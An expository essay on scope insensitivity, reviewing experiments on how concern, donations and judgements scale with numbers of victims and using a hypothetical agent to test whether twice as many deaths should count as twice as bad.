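# Scope insensitivity in moral judgement: should valuations be revised to match judgements?

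## Felt concern, choices and judgements about numbers of deaths

Scope insensitivity is the tendency for people's concern about an outcome to grow much less than the number of people, animals or objects it affects, or not to grow at all. In the best-known example, which Yudkowsky (2007) retells in *Scope Insensitivity*, three groups offered $80, $78 and $88 to save 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds respectively from drowning in oil ponds. Researchers have also found this tendency with human lives. *Scope Insensitivity* by Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015) describes it as a relative unresponsiveness to the number of people at risk in a large catastrophe, and argues that it can lead governments and charities to save fewer people than they could.

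This is more than a psychological curiosity because many people think that numbers matter a great deal. Slovic (2023), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, first published in 2007, describes the common view that if every human life has equal value, then saving N lives is worth N times as much as saving one. This is a linear valuation, meaning that twice as many deaths count exactly twice as much. Some people accept it but neither feel nor choose in accordance with it. Whether they should change their feelings and choices to fit the judgement, give up the judgement, or live with the mismatch is a question for ethics and decision theory, and the answer depends partly on what feelings, choices and moral judgements are.

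### An agent whose distress lags behind its judgement

A hypothetical agent judges that 2N deaths are twice as bad as N deaths, whatever N is, but its distress when it reads about N deaths is $N^{0.3}$, in units chosen so that one death causes one unit. News of 1,000 deaths therefore causes 7.9 units of distress, and news of 2,000 deaths causes 9.8, which is 23% more.

Each doubling of the number of deaths raises the agent's distress by the same 23%, because $2^{0.3}$ is about 1.23. This is true whether the number goes from one to two or from one million to two million. The agent would have to hear of about ten times as many deaths for its distress to double. The first death adds a full unit of distress, while the 1,001st adds about 0.0024 of a unit. Psychologists call this diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each further unit adds less to the response than the one before.

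The exponent of 0.3 is an idealisation with some basis in experiment. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) describes a study by Summers and others in which the perceived death tolls of wars followed a power function with an exponent of 0.32. That study measured how large the tolls seemed, which is not quite the same as how distressing they were. The exponent also rose to 0.99, making the function almost linear, when the experimenters presented the same casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war. So 0.3 is plausible as a figure for one way of presenting the numbers, but not as a constant of human nature. Here the agent's exponent stays fixed to keep the arithmetic simple.

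### "Worse" and "twice as bad"

This agent does care about the second thousand deaths. Its distress, $N^{0.3}$, rises whenever N does, so it ranks any two disasters in the same order by feeling as by judgement. But it also judges that 2,000 deaths are *twice as bad* as 1,000, which is a further claim about a ratio, and its distress is only about 23% greater for 2,000 deaths than for 1,000.

If the agent only ever had to choose between 1,000 deaths and 2,000 deaths, with everything else equal, the further claim would make no difference, because the agent would pick the smaller number whether it followed its distress or its judgement. The ratio matters once the agent has to weigh deaths against something else, such as money or risk. Suppose one policy will certainly lead to 1,000 deaths, another has an even chance of leading to 10,000 deaths or none, and the agent weights each outcome by its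 probability. By its judgement, the risky policy is five times as bad, since half of 10,000 is 5,000. By its distress, the risky policy is very slightly better, because 10,000 deaths cause 15.8 units of distress, half of which is 7.92, while the certain 1,000 deaths cause 7.94. An agent that followed its distress could therefore accept five times the expected number of deaths, even if its distress and its judgement ranked all death tolls in the same order.

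### Three states that can differ

Here, a valuation is the weight an agent gives something, in feeling or in choice. An agent's *felt valuation* of an outcome is the strength of its emotional response to it. Its *revealed valuation* is the weight the outcome has in its choices, which an observer infers from what the agent will give up for it. A *value judgement* is what the agent sincerely says or thinks about how good or bad the outcome is. Economists and psychologists have long distinguished the two kinds of valuation. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) separates "decision utility", the weight of an outcome in a decision, from "experienced utility", its hedonic quality. Revealed valuation is close to decision utility. Felt valuation is a little broader than experienced utility, since it includes distress at events the agent does not itself experience, such as the deaths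 of strangers.

Slovic quotes the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who said he would have risked his life for one suffering man but could discuss in a detached way a nuclear war that destroyed whole cities. He found himself "unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million." He would have reason to say this only if he judged the larger loss to be vastly worse and noticed that his feelings did not match that judgement.

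People can also give victims great weight in their choices while feeling little for them. In *Valuing life* (2024), Slovic recalls that the aid workers whom Robert Jay Lifton studied after the atomic bombings of Japan had to become unfeeling to do their jobs.

A recent experiment points the same way, though less cleanly. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, asked 25 people in the United Kingdom to imagine that they were ministers with up to £100,000 to spend on each of several projects to prevent deaths from flooding. Spending rose with the number of lives, by roughly £13,800 for every tenfold increase. The same people lay in a brain scanner and read headlines about anything from one person to tens of thousands of people at risk of death. When the people at risk were in the home country, activity did not rise with their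 number in any region of the brain, and in many regions it fell. For people abroad, most of the responsive regions were most active at middling numbers. Brain activity is only a proxy for feeling, however, and there is a specific reason for caution here: in ratings after the scan, the participants reported more negative feelings about headlines that affected more people. The spending was hypothetical too. (A gap between reported feeling and choice is not peculiar to people. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, found that models' ratings of how gains and losses would feel did not reliably explain their choices better than the sums of money did.)

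The clearest case involving judgement and choice is a small study by Dickert and colleagues. They asked 41 people in Vienna to imagine distributing donations in a village with a food shortage, and showed them three rules. In one, aid rose at a constant rate with the number of people in need; in another, it rose at a falling rate; in the third, it shrank as the number grew. Participants rated the constant-rate rule highest, and most chose it for themselves. But when they then chose between two projects, most preferred one that would feed 102 of 115 people at risk of starvation to one that would feed 105 of 247.

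The published test statistics correspond to 31 of the 41 participants choosing the constant-rate rule, and 24 of the 36 who answered the later question choosing to save 102 lives. Only ten people had rejected the rule, so at least 14 must have endorsed it and then chosen to save fewer lives. The study shows that a person can endorse the rule and choose against it within a few minutes. It provides little evidence about how large such gaps are when more is at stake, because the difference was only three lives and a high percentage saved is attractive in its own right.

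Participants in an experiment by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues had less chance to notice the inconsistency. Two aid programmes would each save 4,500 refugees, one in a camp of 11,000 and the other in a camp of 250,000. Twenty-two respondents said that neither programme was better. Yet when they compared each one separately with an unrelated road or employment scheme, they favoured the small-camp programme more strongly, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

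Choices can also be more concerned with numbers than judgements are. *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas* (Tassy et al., 2013) found this in a different setting. Participants were generally willing to perform actions they had judged morally unacceptable, and their choices were more utilitarian (more concerned with the total outcome) than their judgements.

### The shapes a valuation can take

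The rule $N^{0.3}$ belongs to a family of curves that psychologists first used to describe the senses. In the nineteenth century E. H. Weber and Gustav Fechner found that people notice a change in a stimulus only when it grows by a fixed percentage, so a bright light must increase more than a dim one for people to notice. Fechner modelled the growth of sensation with a logarithm. S. S. Stevens later found that a power function fitted better, usually with an exponent below one. Slovic notes that with an exponent of 0.5, as in some studies of brightness, a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright.

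Applied to deaths, with X as the response to a single death, the main candidates are these:

- A linear curve, $R = X \times N$. Every death adds the same amount. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues defend this as the right way, in most circumstances, to value lives saved: an effort that saves 200 people has twice the value of one that saves 100.
- A power curve, $R = X \times N^b$ with b between 0 and 1. Every doubling multiplies the response by the same factor, $2^b$.
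- A logarithmic curve, $R = X \times (1 + c \ln N)$, where c is a positive constant. Every doubling adds the same *amount*. The hypothetical flood spending described above followed a curve of this kind.
- A bounded curve, for instance $R = M \times N/(N+h)$. The response climbs towards a ceiling M and never passes it; h is the number of deaths at which it is halfway there. Slovic suggests that human emotion has some such limit, and that the limit protects people from being overwhelmed, but the formula here is just one simple way to draw it.

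The last three are hard to distinguish with only a couple of observations. In the table below, all three give one unit of response for one death and 7.9 units for 1,000 deaths.

| Curve | Formula | 10 deaths | 1,000 deaths | 2,000 deaths | 1,000,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $N$ | 10 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Power | $N^{0.3}$ | 2.0 | 7.9 | 9.8 | 63 |
| Logarithmic | $1 + \ln N$ | 3.3 | 7.9 | 8.6 | 14.8 |
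| Bounded | $8N/(N+7)$ | 4.7 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Doubling deaths from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the response by 23% on the power curve, 9% on the logarithmic curve and about 0.3% on the bounded curve. An agent with the bounded curve still ranks a million deaths as worse than a thousand, but by less than a tenth of a unit, a difference it might never notice in practice. Its problem is more serious than the power-curve agent's, even though both would report the same distress at a disaster that killed 1,000.

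Dickert and colleagues describe two other curves. On the first, $R = X \times N^{-b}$, the response falls as numbers rise, which models compassion that collapses in the face of mass suffering. Feeling and judgement then no longer even rank disasters in the same order. The second bends upwards because, beyond some threshold, further deaths threaten the survival of a whole group, and each one counts for more than the last. Someone who accepted this as a moral view would judge 2N deaths to be more than twice as bad as N once the threshold was passed. The agent with the 0.3 exponent judges linearly throughout, with no such threshold.

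### What the agent has to decide

The agent should first confirm that it has a mismatch. If it reports its distress on a scale from 0 to 100, a rating of 60 cannot double, so the scale may partly explain why reported distress rises so little as the number of deaths increases. It is also unclear whether "twice as much distress" has a definite meaning. If the mismatch remains after these checks, the agent has to work out what its judgement requires. Judging that 2,000 deaths are twice as bad as 1,000 may commit it to paying twice as much to prevent them, to treating risks in a particular way, or to much less than either. The judgement may or may not commit the agent to feeling anything in particular.

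If judging an outcome bad just *is* being disposed to feel or choose against it, there may be no separate judgement for the valuation to match, and the agent has misdescribed its own mind. If the judgement and the valuation are distinct, the agent needs a reason to revise one to fit the other. It cannot assume that the valuation should change, since people sometimes drop a principle because its consequences seem wrong to them.

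If the agent revises its valuation, it still has to decide what to change. It could try to change its feelings, or leave them as they are and decide by calculation. Yudkowsky recommends something close to the second option, which is to think with the part of the mind that processes the numbers on the page as well as the part that is upset by an oil-soaked bird. Under this policy, the agent would still be only 23% more distressed by 2,000 deaths than by 1,000, but it would spend twice as much to prevent them.

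## Measuring how concern changes with the number of victims

To find out whether its concern scales with the number of victims, an agent has to vary that number, hold everything else fixed and compare its responses. Researchers studying other people can ask different groups about different numbers and compare their average responses, or ask the same person about several numbers. Both methods are difficult because other things usually change with the number of victims. Helping more people may cost more or seem less likely to work, and it may feel no better to the donor.

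### Paying for birds and rescue equipment

The $80, $78 and $88 offered for birds come from a contingent valuation survey, in which researchers ask people what they would pay for something that has no market price. Desvousges and colleagues (1993) stopped shoppers in Atlanta malls and asked what they would pay for nets over waste-oil ponds where migrating birds were drowning. Each shopper read about only one of the three numbers of birds. The average offer was 10% higher for saving a hundred times as many birds.

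A flaw in the survey's wording makes this result less striking. The questionnaire described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. A shopper who relied on these phrases and ignored the raw numbers would have seen almost no difference between the first two versions and only a modest difference in the third. The survey therefore shows that people can overlook a hundredfold difference when the wording makes every version sound small, but it is weaker evidence that they would overlook it if the wording made the difference plain.

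Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing Public Goods*, varied the breadth of the cause rather than a number. They telephoned residents of Vancouver and asked one group what they would pay for better environmental services, including preparation for disasters. They asked a second group about disaster preparation alone, and a third about only one part of it, equipment and trained staff for rescues. The median answers were $50, $50 and $25. But people who first named a sum for the broad category and then said how much of it should go to rescue equipment gave the equipment far less than people who priced it alone. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that respondents were paying for the moral satisfaction of contributing. In support, they found that one group's ratings of how satisfying it would be to give to various causes predicted how much other people would pay for them.

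### Saving the same number of people from a larger disaster

In their refugee-camp experiments, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues kept the number of people saved constant and varied the number at risk. The size of the camp should make no difference on a linear valuation, but it makes a large difference to an agent whose distress at $N$ deaths is $N^{0.3}$. If everyone in the camp would otherwise die, saving 4,500 people out of 11,000 reduces the agent's distress by 2.4 units, while saving 4,500 out of 250,000 reduces it by only 0.23.

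In the first experiment, 54 economics students compared aid to each camp with an unrelated scheme on a scale from −6 (strongly against the aid) to +6 (strongly for it). Ratings averaged 0.45 for the small camp and −0.20 for the large one. When the researchers then asked directly where it was better to save the 4,500 lives, 44% chose the smaller camp, 14% chose the larger, and 42% had no preference.

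The second experiment produced a much bigger effect. The researchers asked 162 students at the University of Oregon to consider sending a water-purification plane that could keep about 1,500 people alive each day. The students judged one camp at a time. On a scale from 0 to 8, they rated the benefit at 6.46 for camps of 11,000 people and 4.54 for camps of 250,000. They would have sent the plane to the small camps 93% of the time and to the large ones 59% of the time. These figures exclude the 17% of students who wrongly believed the plane would save more people in a small camp.

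There are two reasons to be cautious about this second experiment. Each page gave the plane's effect as a percentage of the camp's water needs, but the figure of 1,500 lives appeared only in the introduction, so students had to remember the number of lives while looking at an irrelevant percentage. The ratings were also a poor measure of quantity. Students rated a plane that was certain to work at 5.67 and one with a 60% chance of working at 5.33. The second plane would save 40% fewer people on average, but its rating was only 6% lower. Treating these ratings as amounts of value would imply that the students hardly cared whether the plane worked.

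Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization*, repeated both experiments with a total of 4,799 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The second experiment replicated twice, with camp size having about as large an effect as in the original in one repetition and a less than half as large but still substantial effect in the other. The first experiment failed to replicate three times, and each time people favoured the programme that saved a *smaller* proportion of those at risk. This undermines the apparent inconsistency of the students who saw no difference between the camps but favoured the small one in indirect comparisons, because people in these much larger samples tended to favour the large camp in the same kind of comparison. Ziano and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for this reversal, including the way people compare the programmes and a wish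 to put their own country first.

### One sick child and eight

Concern might even fall as the number of victims grows, as on one of the curves in the previous section. Slovic sums up this view as "the more who die, the less we care".

Much of the evidence comes from appeals for sick children. In *The "identified victim" effect* (2005), Kogut and Ritov asked students in Israel to contribute to an expensive treatment for either one child or a group of eight. The sum needed was the same in both cases, so a donation to the group would help save eight times as many children. Only some students saw the children's names, ages and pictures. Students gave considerably more to a single child when that child was identified, but identifying the children made much less difference when there were eight. They also reported more distress about one identified child than about an identified group.

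Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, looked for where this decline begins. They asked 208 Swedish students how much of 70 kronor they would give to a seven-year-old girl, a nine-year-old boy, or both. The average was 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for two. They then gave another 168 students 70 kronor each in real money and invited them to donate. The averages were closer, at 24.5 kronor for one child and 21.5 for two, and the difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test. In a third experiment, 107 students each responded to one, two and eight children while electrodes recorded activity in the cheek muscles used in smiling. Donations and muscle activity both declined as the number of children increased.

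These findings have not held up well. FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one repetition of the study by Kogut and Ritov and records it as a failure. In that repetition, 1,835 American adults read about one sick child or eight and said how much of an imaginary $5 they would give. The average was about $3 whatever the number of children, and neither distress nor compassion differed between one child and eight. The $5 limit may have hidden some differences, since many people offered the whole sum, but it cannot explain why the reported feelings were also the same. (The atlas also lists a failed replication of a related and even better-known study by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*.)

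*Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (2022) reports a similarly disappointing result from a team that included researchers at two institutions where work on fading compassion began. The team repeated an experiment in which 120 people had read about one child or eight children in Darfur. In the original, people told to expect a request for money felt less compassion for eight children than for one. The new sample of 1,177 Americans felt more compassion for eight, whether or not they were told to expect a request, and their mood was worse after seeing eight. The effect was small, with the number of children accounting for about 2% of the variation in compassion. The amounts people said they would donate did not reliably differ.

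Sample size probably explains some of this disagreement. The team calculated that a study would need 787 participants to have a good chance of detecting a small effect, and the original had less than a sixth of that. The team also notes that published results range from a moderate fall in concern, through no difference, to a small rise. Butts, Lunt and colleagues (2019), in *Helping one or helping many*, describe demonstrations of a fall as common in the literature, but published studies would overstate how common the fall is if researchers are less likely to publish null results. Culture may also matter. Kogut, Slovic and Västfjäll (2015), in *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions*, found that people from collectivist cultures, which emphasise interdependence, were more likely to give similar amounts to one child and to eight.

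The claim that concern falls as numbers rise is therefore much less secure than the claim that it fails to rise in proportion. In the failed replication, eight children attracted no more money than one, as scope insensitivity predicts, although $500,000 would have saved either the one child or all eight. Anyone who valued the children equally and cared about how much their donation achieved would have had a reason to give more to the group. On this evidence, the hypothetical agent has little reason to expect its distress to fall when it hears of a larger disaster, but good reason to expect it to rise only slightly.

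### Four other explanations for a flat response

**A limited budget.** Someone who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds may not have $8,000 to save 200,000. They might also set aside a small sum for good causes and refuse to exceed it. In either case, their offers would stop rising before their concern did.

Researchers can test whether a limited budget explains flat spending by having people spend someone else's money or by looking at sums well below the limit. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler's flood protection experiment did both. Participants, who imagined they were ministers, spent an average of £13,175 to save one person in the United Kingdom. At that rate, they would have spent £65,875 to save five people, well within the £100,000 available for each project, but they spent only about £14,900. At most three of the 25 participants spent the full amount on one, five or 32 people, so the limit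 cannot explain why spending rose so little between one person and five. The limit does prevent the experiment from testing linear valuation at higher numbers, because anyone spending £13,175 per life could not afford to save an eighth person.

Giving two programmes the same cost also keeps the budget from affecting the choice between them. When the Viennese participants in the study by Dickert and colleagues chose to feed 102 people instead of 105, they saved no money.

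Kahneman and Knetsch favoured the explanation that people give because it makes them feel generous. If helping 2,000 birds feels as generous as helping 200,000, people will pay about the same for each. Their payments would then measure what the feeling is worth to them and show little about what the birds are worth. A person could be distressed in proportion to the number of dead birds and still pay $80 regardless of the number, for the pleasure of having helped.

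To separate concern from the pleasure of giving, researchers need to measure concern without offering people a chance to give. The studies by Västfjäll and colleagues cannot do this, because they asked participants how they felt about *donating*. Those feelings statistically accounted for the difference in donations between one child and two, but we would expect that whether people were responding to the children or to the pleasure of giving. The researchers say that the smiling muscles might also respond to either. The Darfur replication comes closer, because the team told only about half of the participants that they would have to say how much they would donate. The others also felt somewhat more compassion for eight children than for one, but far from eight times as much, as far as a rating scale can show. They may still have been thinking about donations, because the materials resembled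 a charity appeal and one item on the compassion scale was about giving money. The experiment therefore suggests, but does not establish, that the pleasure of giving is not the only reason people respond weakly to number.

A donor might reasonably expect aid to be less effective in a huge, chaotic camp. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues considered two such worries, riots over scarce water and disease spreading more easily. When they asked for reasons in their first experiment, only one participant mentioned riots. Seven mentioned contagion, but several of those used it as a reason to help the larger camp. Their second experiment was a better test because both dangers should be greatest in a large camp that has received little help so far. People with these worries should have marked down the plane most there, but participants marked it down by about the same amount in large camps that already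 had most of the water they needed.

To test whether people doubted that a donation would help, Västfjäll and colleagues asked how likely it was to make a real difference. People thought this slightly less likely with two children than with one (4.1 against 4.4 on a five-point scale), but that did not explain the difference in how much they gave.

Outside the laboratory, doubt about effectiveness is much harder to rule out. Dickert and colleagues compare two disasters in 2010. The earthquake in Haiti affected about 3 million people and drew more than $3 billion in aid, or roughly $1,000 a person. The floods in Pakistan affected about 20 million and drew $2.2 billion, or roughly $110 a person. They warn that aid may have been easier to obtain or more efficient in Pakistan, so the gap is not clear evidence of insensitivity to number. Some costs also hardly depend on how many people benefit.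 A village well costs much the same whether 50 people drink from it or 500, so a donor who offers the same amount in each case may be basing the offer on the cost of the well.

In the bird survey, each person saw only one number. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the people who read about 200,000 birds were much less generous by nature than the others, but it does not ensure that the groups used the same standard. Someone rating the benefit of a programme from "extremely low" to "extremely high" has to decide what to compare it with, and may compare aid to a small camp with other aid to small camps. Two groups could then give the same rating even though they valued the programmes differently. Researchers can address this by asking the same person about more than one number.

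### Whether a single answer can be wrong

This last explanation leads to a more general defence of the people in the bird survey. There is no correct price for a bird, so a shopper who offers $80 to save 2,000 birds is not mistaken, and neither is another who offers $88 to save 200,000. Nobody offered both sums, so on this view the inconsistency is only between the averages, and no individual needs to correct their answer.

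Random assignment answers part of this defence. If the groups were alike, the shoppers who read about 2,000 birds would have offered about the same on average if they had read about 200,000. So the typical shopper would have given much the same answer to either question. But someone could do that without thinking the two outcomes equally good. A person with no idea what a reasonable amount would be might name the same sum to show they care, whatever the number of birds.

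Results are harder to explain away when the same person answers several versions of a question. In the flood experiment, each of the 25 ministers set a budget for projects of every size. On average they spent £13,175 to save one British person but only £7.04 per person to save 10,812. They had every opportunity to notice the pattern, and few are likely to have recognised the test's purpose, because the experimenters had selected people who had not studied psychology, economics, mathematics or physics at university.

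Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues used this kind of design and found large differences between individuals. They asked 165 students to imagine running a charitable foundation and to state the smallest number of lives a new treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. The three diseases killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year. About 65% of the students required more lives saved for the deadlier diseases, with medians of 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. Slovic points out that this amounts to paying $1,111 a life for the disease that killed the fewest people and $100 for the one that killed the most. Another 28% asked for the same number each time, with a median of only 100. An average over all the students would have hidden this group, which showed no numbing.

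Even a student who raised the requirement may have had a defensible reason. A treatment for a common disease can reach more patients, so a foundation might expect it to save more lives for the same money and refuse to fund one that fell short. That reason is harder to apply to the second part of the experiment, in which the same students ranked three specific treatments. One would save 10,000 of the 15,000, another 15,000 of the 160,000, and the third 20,000 of the 290,000. More than 60% now ranked them by the number of lives saved, and about 16% by the proportion.

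People are generally more sensitive to numbers when they see the options together. *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (2005) reports that a single identified child has an advantage over a group when people consider one appeal at a time, but that people tend to favour the group when they have to choose between them. Visitors to the crowdfunding website GoFundMe see many appeals side by side. In *Compassion for all*, Meier found that GoFundMe campaigns for larger groups raised more money, although each additional victim added less than the one before. Meier controlled for campaign type and description, but larger groups may also have more friends and relatives who donate and spread the word.

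Answers given side by side may not be a person's real valuations, because someone who sees both numbers may work out which pair of answers looks consistent and give that. The order of the questions can also matter. Andersson and Svensson (2014), in *Scale sensitivity and question order in the contingent valuation method*, asked 200 Swedish students what they would pay for safer buses. One bus company reduced the risk of death by 4 in 100,000 and another by 6 in 100,000. Students who considered the smaller reduction first were more sensitive to the difference, whereas an earlier Danish study of air pollution had found greater sensitivity when people considered the larger benefit first. Among students who would pay something for both reductions, the average offer was 1.58 times as much for the larger one, close to the ratio of 1.5 between the risk reductions. But only 14% offered exactly 1.5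 times as much, and the average was close to proportional mainly because students who offered more than that balanced those who offered less.

The agent's distress is a response to one disaster at a time (separate evaluation), but when it judges that 2,000 deaths are twice as bad as 1,000, it is comparing two disasters (joint evaluation). This difference may explain part of the mismatch between its distress and its judgement. The agent could check by considering both disasters together and seeing whether its distress at the larger one grows. If it does, the agent still has to decide which of the two reactions counts as its felt valuation. It will usually have the weaker one, because most news covers one disaster at a time.

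### How much sensitivity is enough

Economists have argued about these tests for more than thirty years, partly because a great deal of money depends on them. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, contingent valuation was a way to price damage to wildlife that most people would never see, and Exxon paid for research that questioned the method, including the bird survey. In 1993 a panel of economists convened by the US government concluded that such surveys could be a starting point for assessing damages. The panel also took it as a sign that a survey was unreliable if its results did not respond adequately to the size of the damage, but it was hard to say how much response was adequate.

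Andersson and Svensson distinguish a weak test, which people pass if they pay more for a larger benefit, from a strong one, which they pass if they pay nearly in proportion. For small reductions in a person's own risk of death, standard economic theory supports the strong test. Suppose someone has wealth $w$ and a probability $p$ of dying. Having that wealth is worth $u_a(w)$ to them if they live and $u_d(w)$ if they die, perhaps because they can leave it to their children. Their expected utility is

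$$(1-p)\,u_a(w) + p\,u_d(w),$$

and the rate at which they should trade money for a reduction in risk is

$$V = \frac{u_a(w)-u_d(w)}{(1-p)\,u_a'(w) + p\,u_d'(w)}.$$

The numerator is how much better it is for them to live than to die, and the denominator is the expected value to them of one more unit of money. A tiny change in risk hardly alters either, so they should pay about $V$ times the reduction in risk. Someone who would pay $200 to reduce the risk by 4 in 100,000 should pay close to $300 to reduce it by 6 in 100,000. This holds only while the payment is a small part of their income.

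People rarely meet this standard. Andersson and Svensson cite Hammitt and Graham's review of 25 studies on what people would pay to protect health or safety. Most of the studies passed the weak test, but none passed the strong one.

In theory, valuations of birds and landscapes can be much less sensitive to scope, because a person may reasonably care more about the first thousand birds than about the hundredth thousand, just as they care more about their first coat than their tenth. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, argued that failures came mainly from poor surveys, with vague descriptions and hurried interviews, and listed around three dozen studies, most of which had detected sensitivity. Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, replied that detecting some sensitivity is not enough. He drew on a review by Desvousges, Mathews and Train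 of 109 studies, in which a little over a third passed a scope test, about one in seven failed, and the rest had mixed results. Most studies therefore find sensitivity in at least some of their comparisons, but only a minority find it consistently.

Counts of this kind have another weakness, which is that whether a study passes depends on its size. An increase from $80 to $88 for a hundred times as many birds would be statistically significant in a large enough survey, and the survey would then pass the weak test with the same results that made the original famous. Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible Responsiveness to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, proposed reporting the scope elasticity instead, which is roughly the percentage by which payment rises when the quantity rises by 1%. Between two observations it can be calculated as

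$$E = \frac{\ln(R_2/R_1)}{\ln(N_2/N_1)},$$

where $R$ is the response and $N$ the number of people or animals. A linear valuation has an elasticity of 1, a flat one has an elasticity of 0, and for a power curve the elasticity is simply the exponent. The table applies the formula to average responses in several of the experiments above.

| Response | Numbers compared | Average responses | Elasticity |
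|---|---|---|---|
| Offers in the bird survey | 2,000 and 200,000 birds | $80 and $88 | 0.02 |
| Flood spending, Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler | 1 and 5 people | £13,175 and £14,860 | 0.07 |
| Flood spending, Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler | 1 and 10,812 people | £13,175 and £76,100 | 0.19 |
| Real donations, Västfjäll and colleagues | 1 and 2 children | 24.5 and 21.5 kronor | −0.19 |
| The hypothetical agent's distress | 1,000 and 2,000 deaths | 7.9 and 9.8 units | 0.30 |

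These figures are rough and measure different things, but they show that the agent's exponent of 0.3 is not an exaggeration. They also show that asking only whether a response is sensitive misses how weak the sensitivity can be. The flood spending rose reliably with the number of lives, so it passes the weak test, but the relationship was much closer to flat than to linear. *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020) addresses the related problem of explaining a low figure from a survey, which can result from diminishing value, a warm feeling from giving or a badly described programme.

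Hausman favours a test that can distinguish diminishing value from a failure to register the quantity. If someone would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000, then once the first 2,000 are safe they should pay only $8 more to save the other 198,000. If they would pay another $80 or so, their answers are inconsistent, and diminishing value cannot explain the inconsistency. The test is difficult to run because respondents have to believe that someone has already saved the first 2,000 birds and charged them for it. However, it checks for consistency without requiring that every bird count equally.

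The agent with the fixed exponent would satisfy an economist who required only that its distress be consistent and increase with every death. Preventing 2,000 deaths spares it 9.8 units of distress. If it prevents them in two stages, the first thousand spares it 1.8 units and the second thousand 7.9, the same total apart from rounding. An elasticity of 0.3 is inadequate for this agent only if its own judgement that 2N deaths are twice as bad as N requires a valuation with an elasticity of 1.

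## Whether twice as many deaths are twice as bad

The agent has no reason to adjust its distress to match a false judgement, so it should first ask why 2N deaths would be exactly twice as bad as N deaths, and not just worse.

### Why deaths might add up

One argument for the judgement starts from a single death. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, argues that the value of saving one life does not depend on how many other people there are on the far side of the planet, or on how well their lives are going. Similarly, someone who dies in a flood loses the rest of their life whether the flood kills nobody else or 999 others. If every death adds the same amount of badness, $c$, then the badness of N deaths is

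$$B(N) = \underbrace{c + c + \dots + c}_{N \text{ times}} = cN,$$

and so $B(2N) = 2B(N)$, which is the agent's judgement.

This argument assumes that all the deaths are equally bad and that no death makes another one better or worse. The second assumption can hold even when the deaths together cause extra harm to other people, because the agent can count that harm separately. For example, losing both of a village's two doctors may be more than twice as bad as losing one, because if only one died, that doctor's patients could go to the other. The extra badness is harm to the patients. Yudkowsky limits the claim to harms that happen to different people and do not interact.

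It is also unclear what "twice as bad" means, since there is no standard unit of badness. On one common account, 2,000 deaths are twice as bad as 1,000 if a 50% chance of 2,000 deaths is exactly as bad as 1,000 deaths for certain. Someone's judgement about how much worse 2,000 deaths are then has consequences for which gambles they should take.

### One disaster or two

Suppose the agent reads about two floods, a week apart, that each killed 1,000 people. Each report causes 7.9 units of distress, for a total of 15.9 (calculated before rounding). One flood that killed 2,000 would have caused 9.8. The agent is 62% more distressed by the same number of deaths when they are split between two reports. Often only a national border or an editor's decision determines whether people hear about one disaster or two.

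An agent that acted on these feelings would make terrible choices. Preventing two disasters that would each kill 199 people would spare it slightly more distress than preventing one that would kill 2,000, so it would save 398 people and let 2,000 die. In a similar example from Yudkowsky, $100 can pay for either one effort that saves 50,000 lives or five that save 5,000 each. On the distress curve, the five smaller efforts are worth 64 units in total and the large one 26, so the agent would save 25,000 people instead of 50,000.

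The agent could also lose money. It might pay the equivalent of 15 units for a programme to prevent two floods, come to see the floods as the result of a single storm, and sell the programme for the equivalent of 10. A dealer who could switch the agent's view back and forth could profit from it repeatedly.

The agent can avoid all of this by adding up the deaths before it applies the curve. Two thousand deaths then count for 9.8 units whether it hears about them in one report or in fifty. It will also choose the effort that saves 50,000 people, because that only requires it to prefer saving more people to saving fewer, not to value them linearly. So the splitting test is a good objection to responding to disasters one at a time, but not to every curved valuation.

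### Gambling with lives

Suppose that 2,000 people are in danger. The agent can save 1,000 of them for certain, or take a 60% chance of saving all 2,000 and a 40% chance of saving nobody. If it applies its distress curve to the number of lives saved, the certain rescue is worth 7.94 units and the gamble is worth 60% of 9.78, or 5.87. It therefore chooses the certain rescue, although the gamble would save 1,200 people on average, 200 more than the certain rescue. It would refuse the gamble unless the chance of success were above 81%.

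If the agent faced the choice 100 times, and the gambles were independent, it would save 100,000 people by always playing safe. It would save 120,000 on average by always gambling, with about a 97% chance of saving more than 100,000.

Yudkowsky uses a similar choice in *Feeling Moral*, between saving 400 people for certain and a 90% chance of saving 500. Most people choose to save the 400, which Yudkowsky thinks is foolish because the gamble saves 450 on average. He says this calculation is appropriate because each life saved is worth the same however many others are saved. But someone with a curved valuation denies this, so the example does not settle the disagreement.

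*On expected utility, part 2* gives a different argument for gambling. Suppose someone prefers a 50% chance of saving five people to saving one for certain, and a 50% chance of saving 15 to saving five for certain. If they won the first gamble, they would want to give up saving the five to take the second. So they seem to have reason to prefer a 25% chance of saving 15 people to saving one for certain. This argument works on people who already like both 50% gambles. An agent that values lives saved by the 0.3 curve would refuse both, so it could consistently reject the conclusion.

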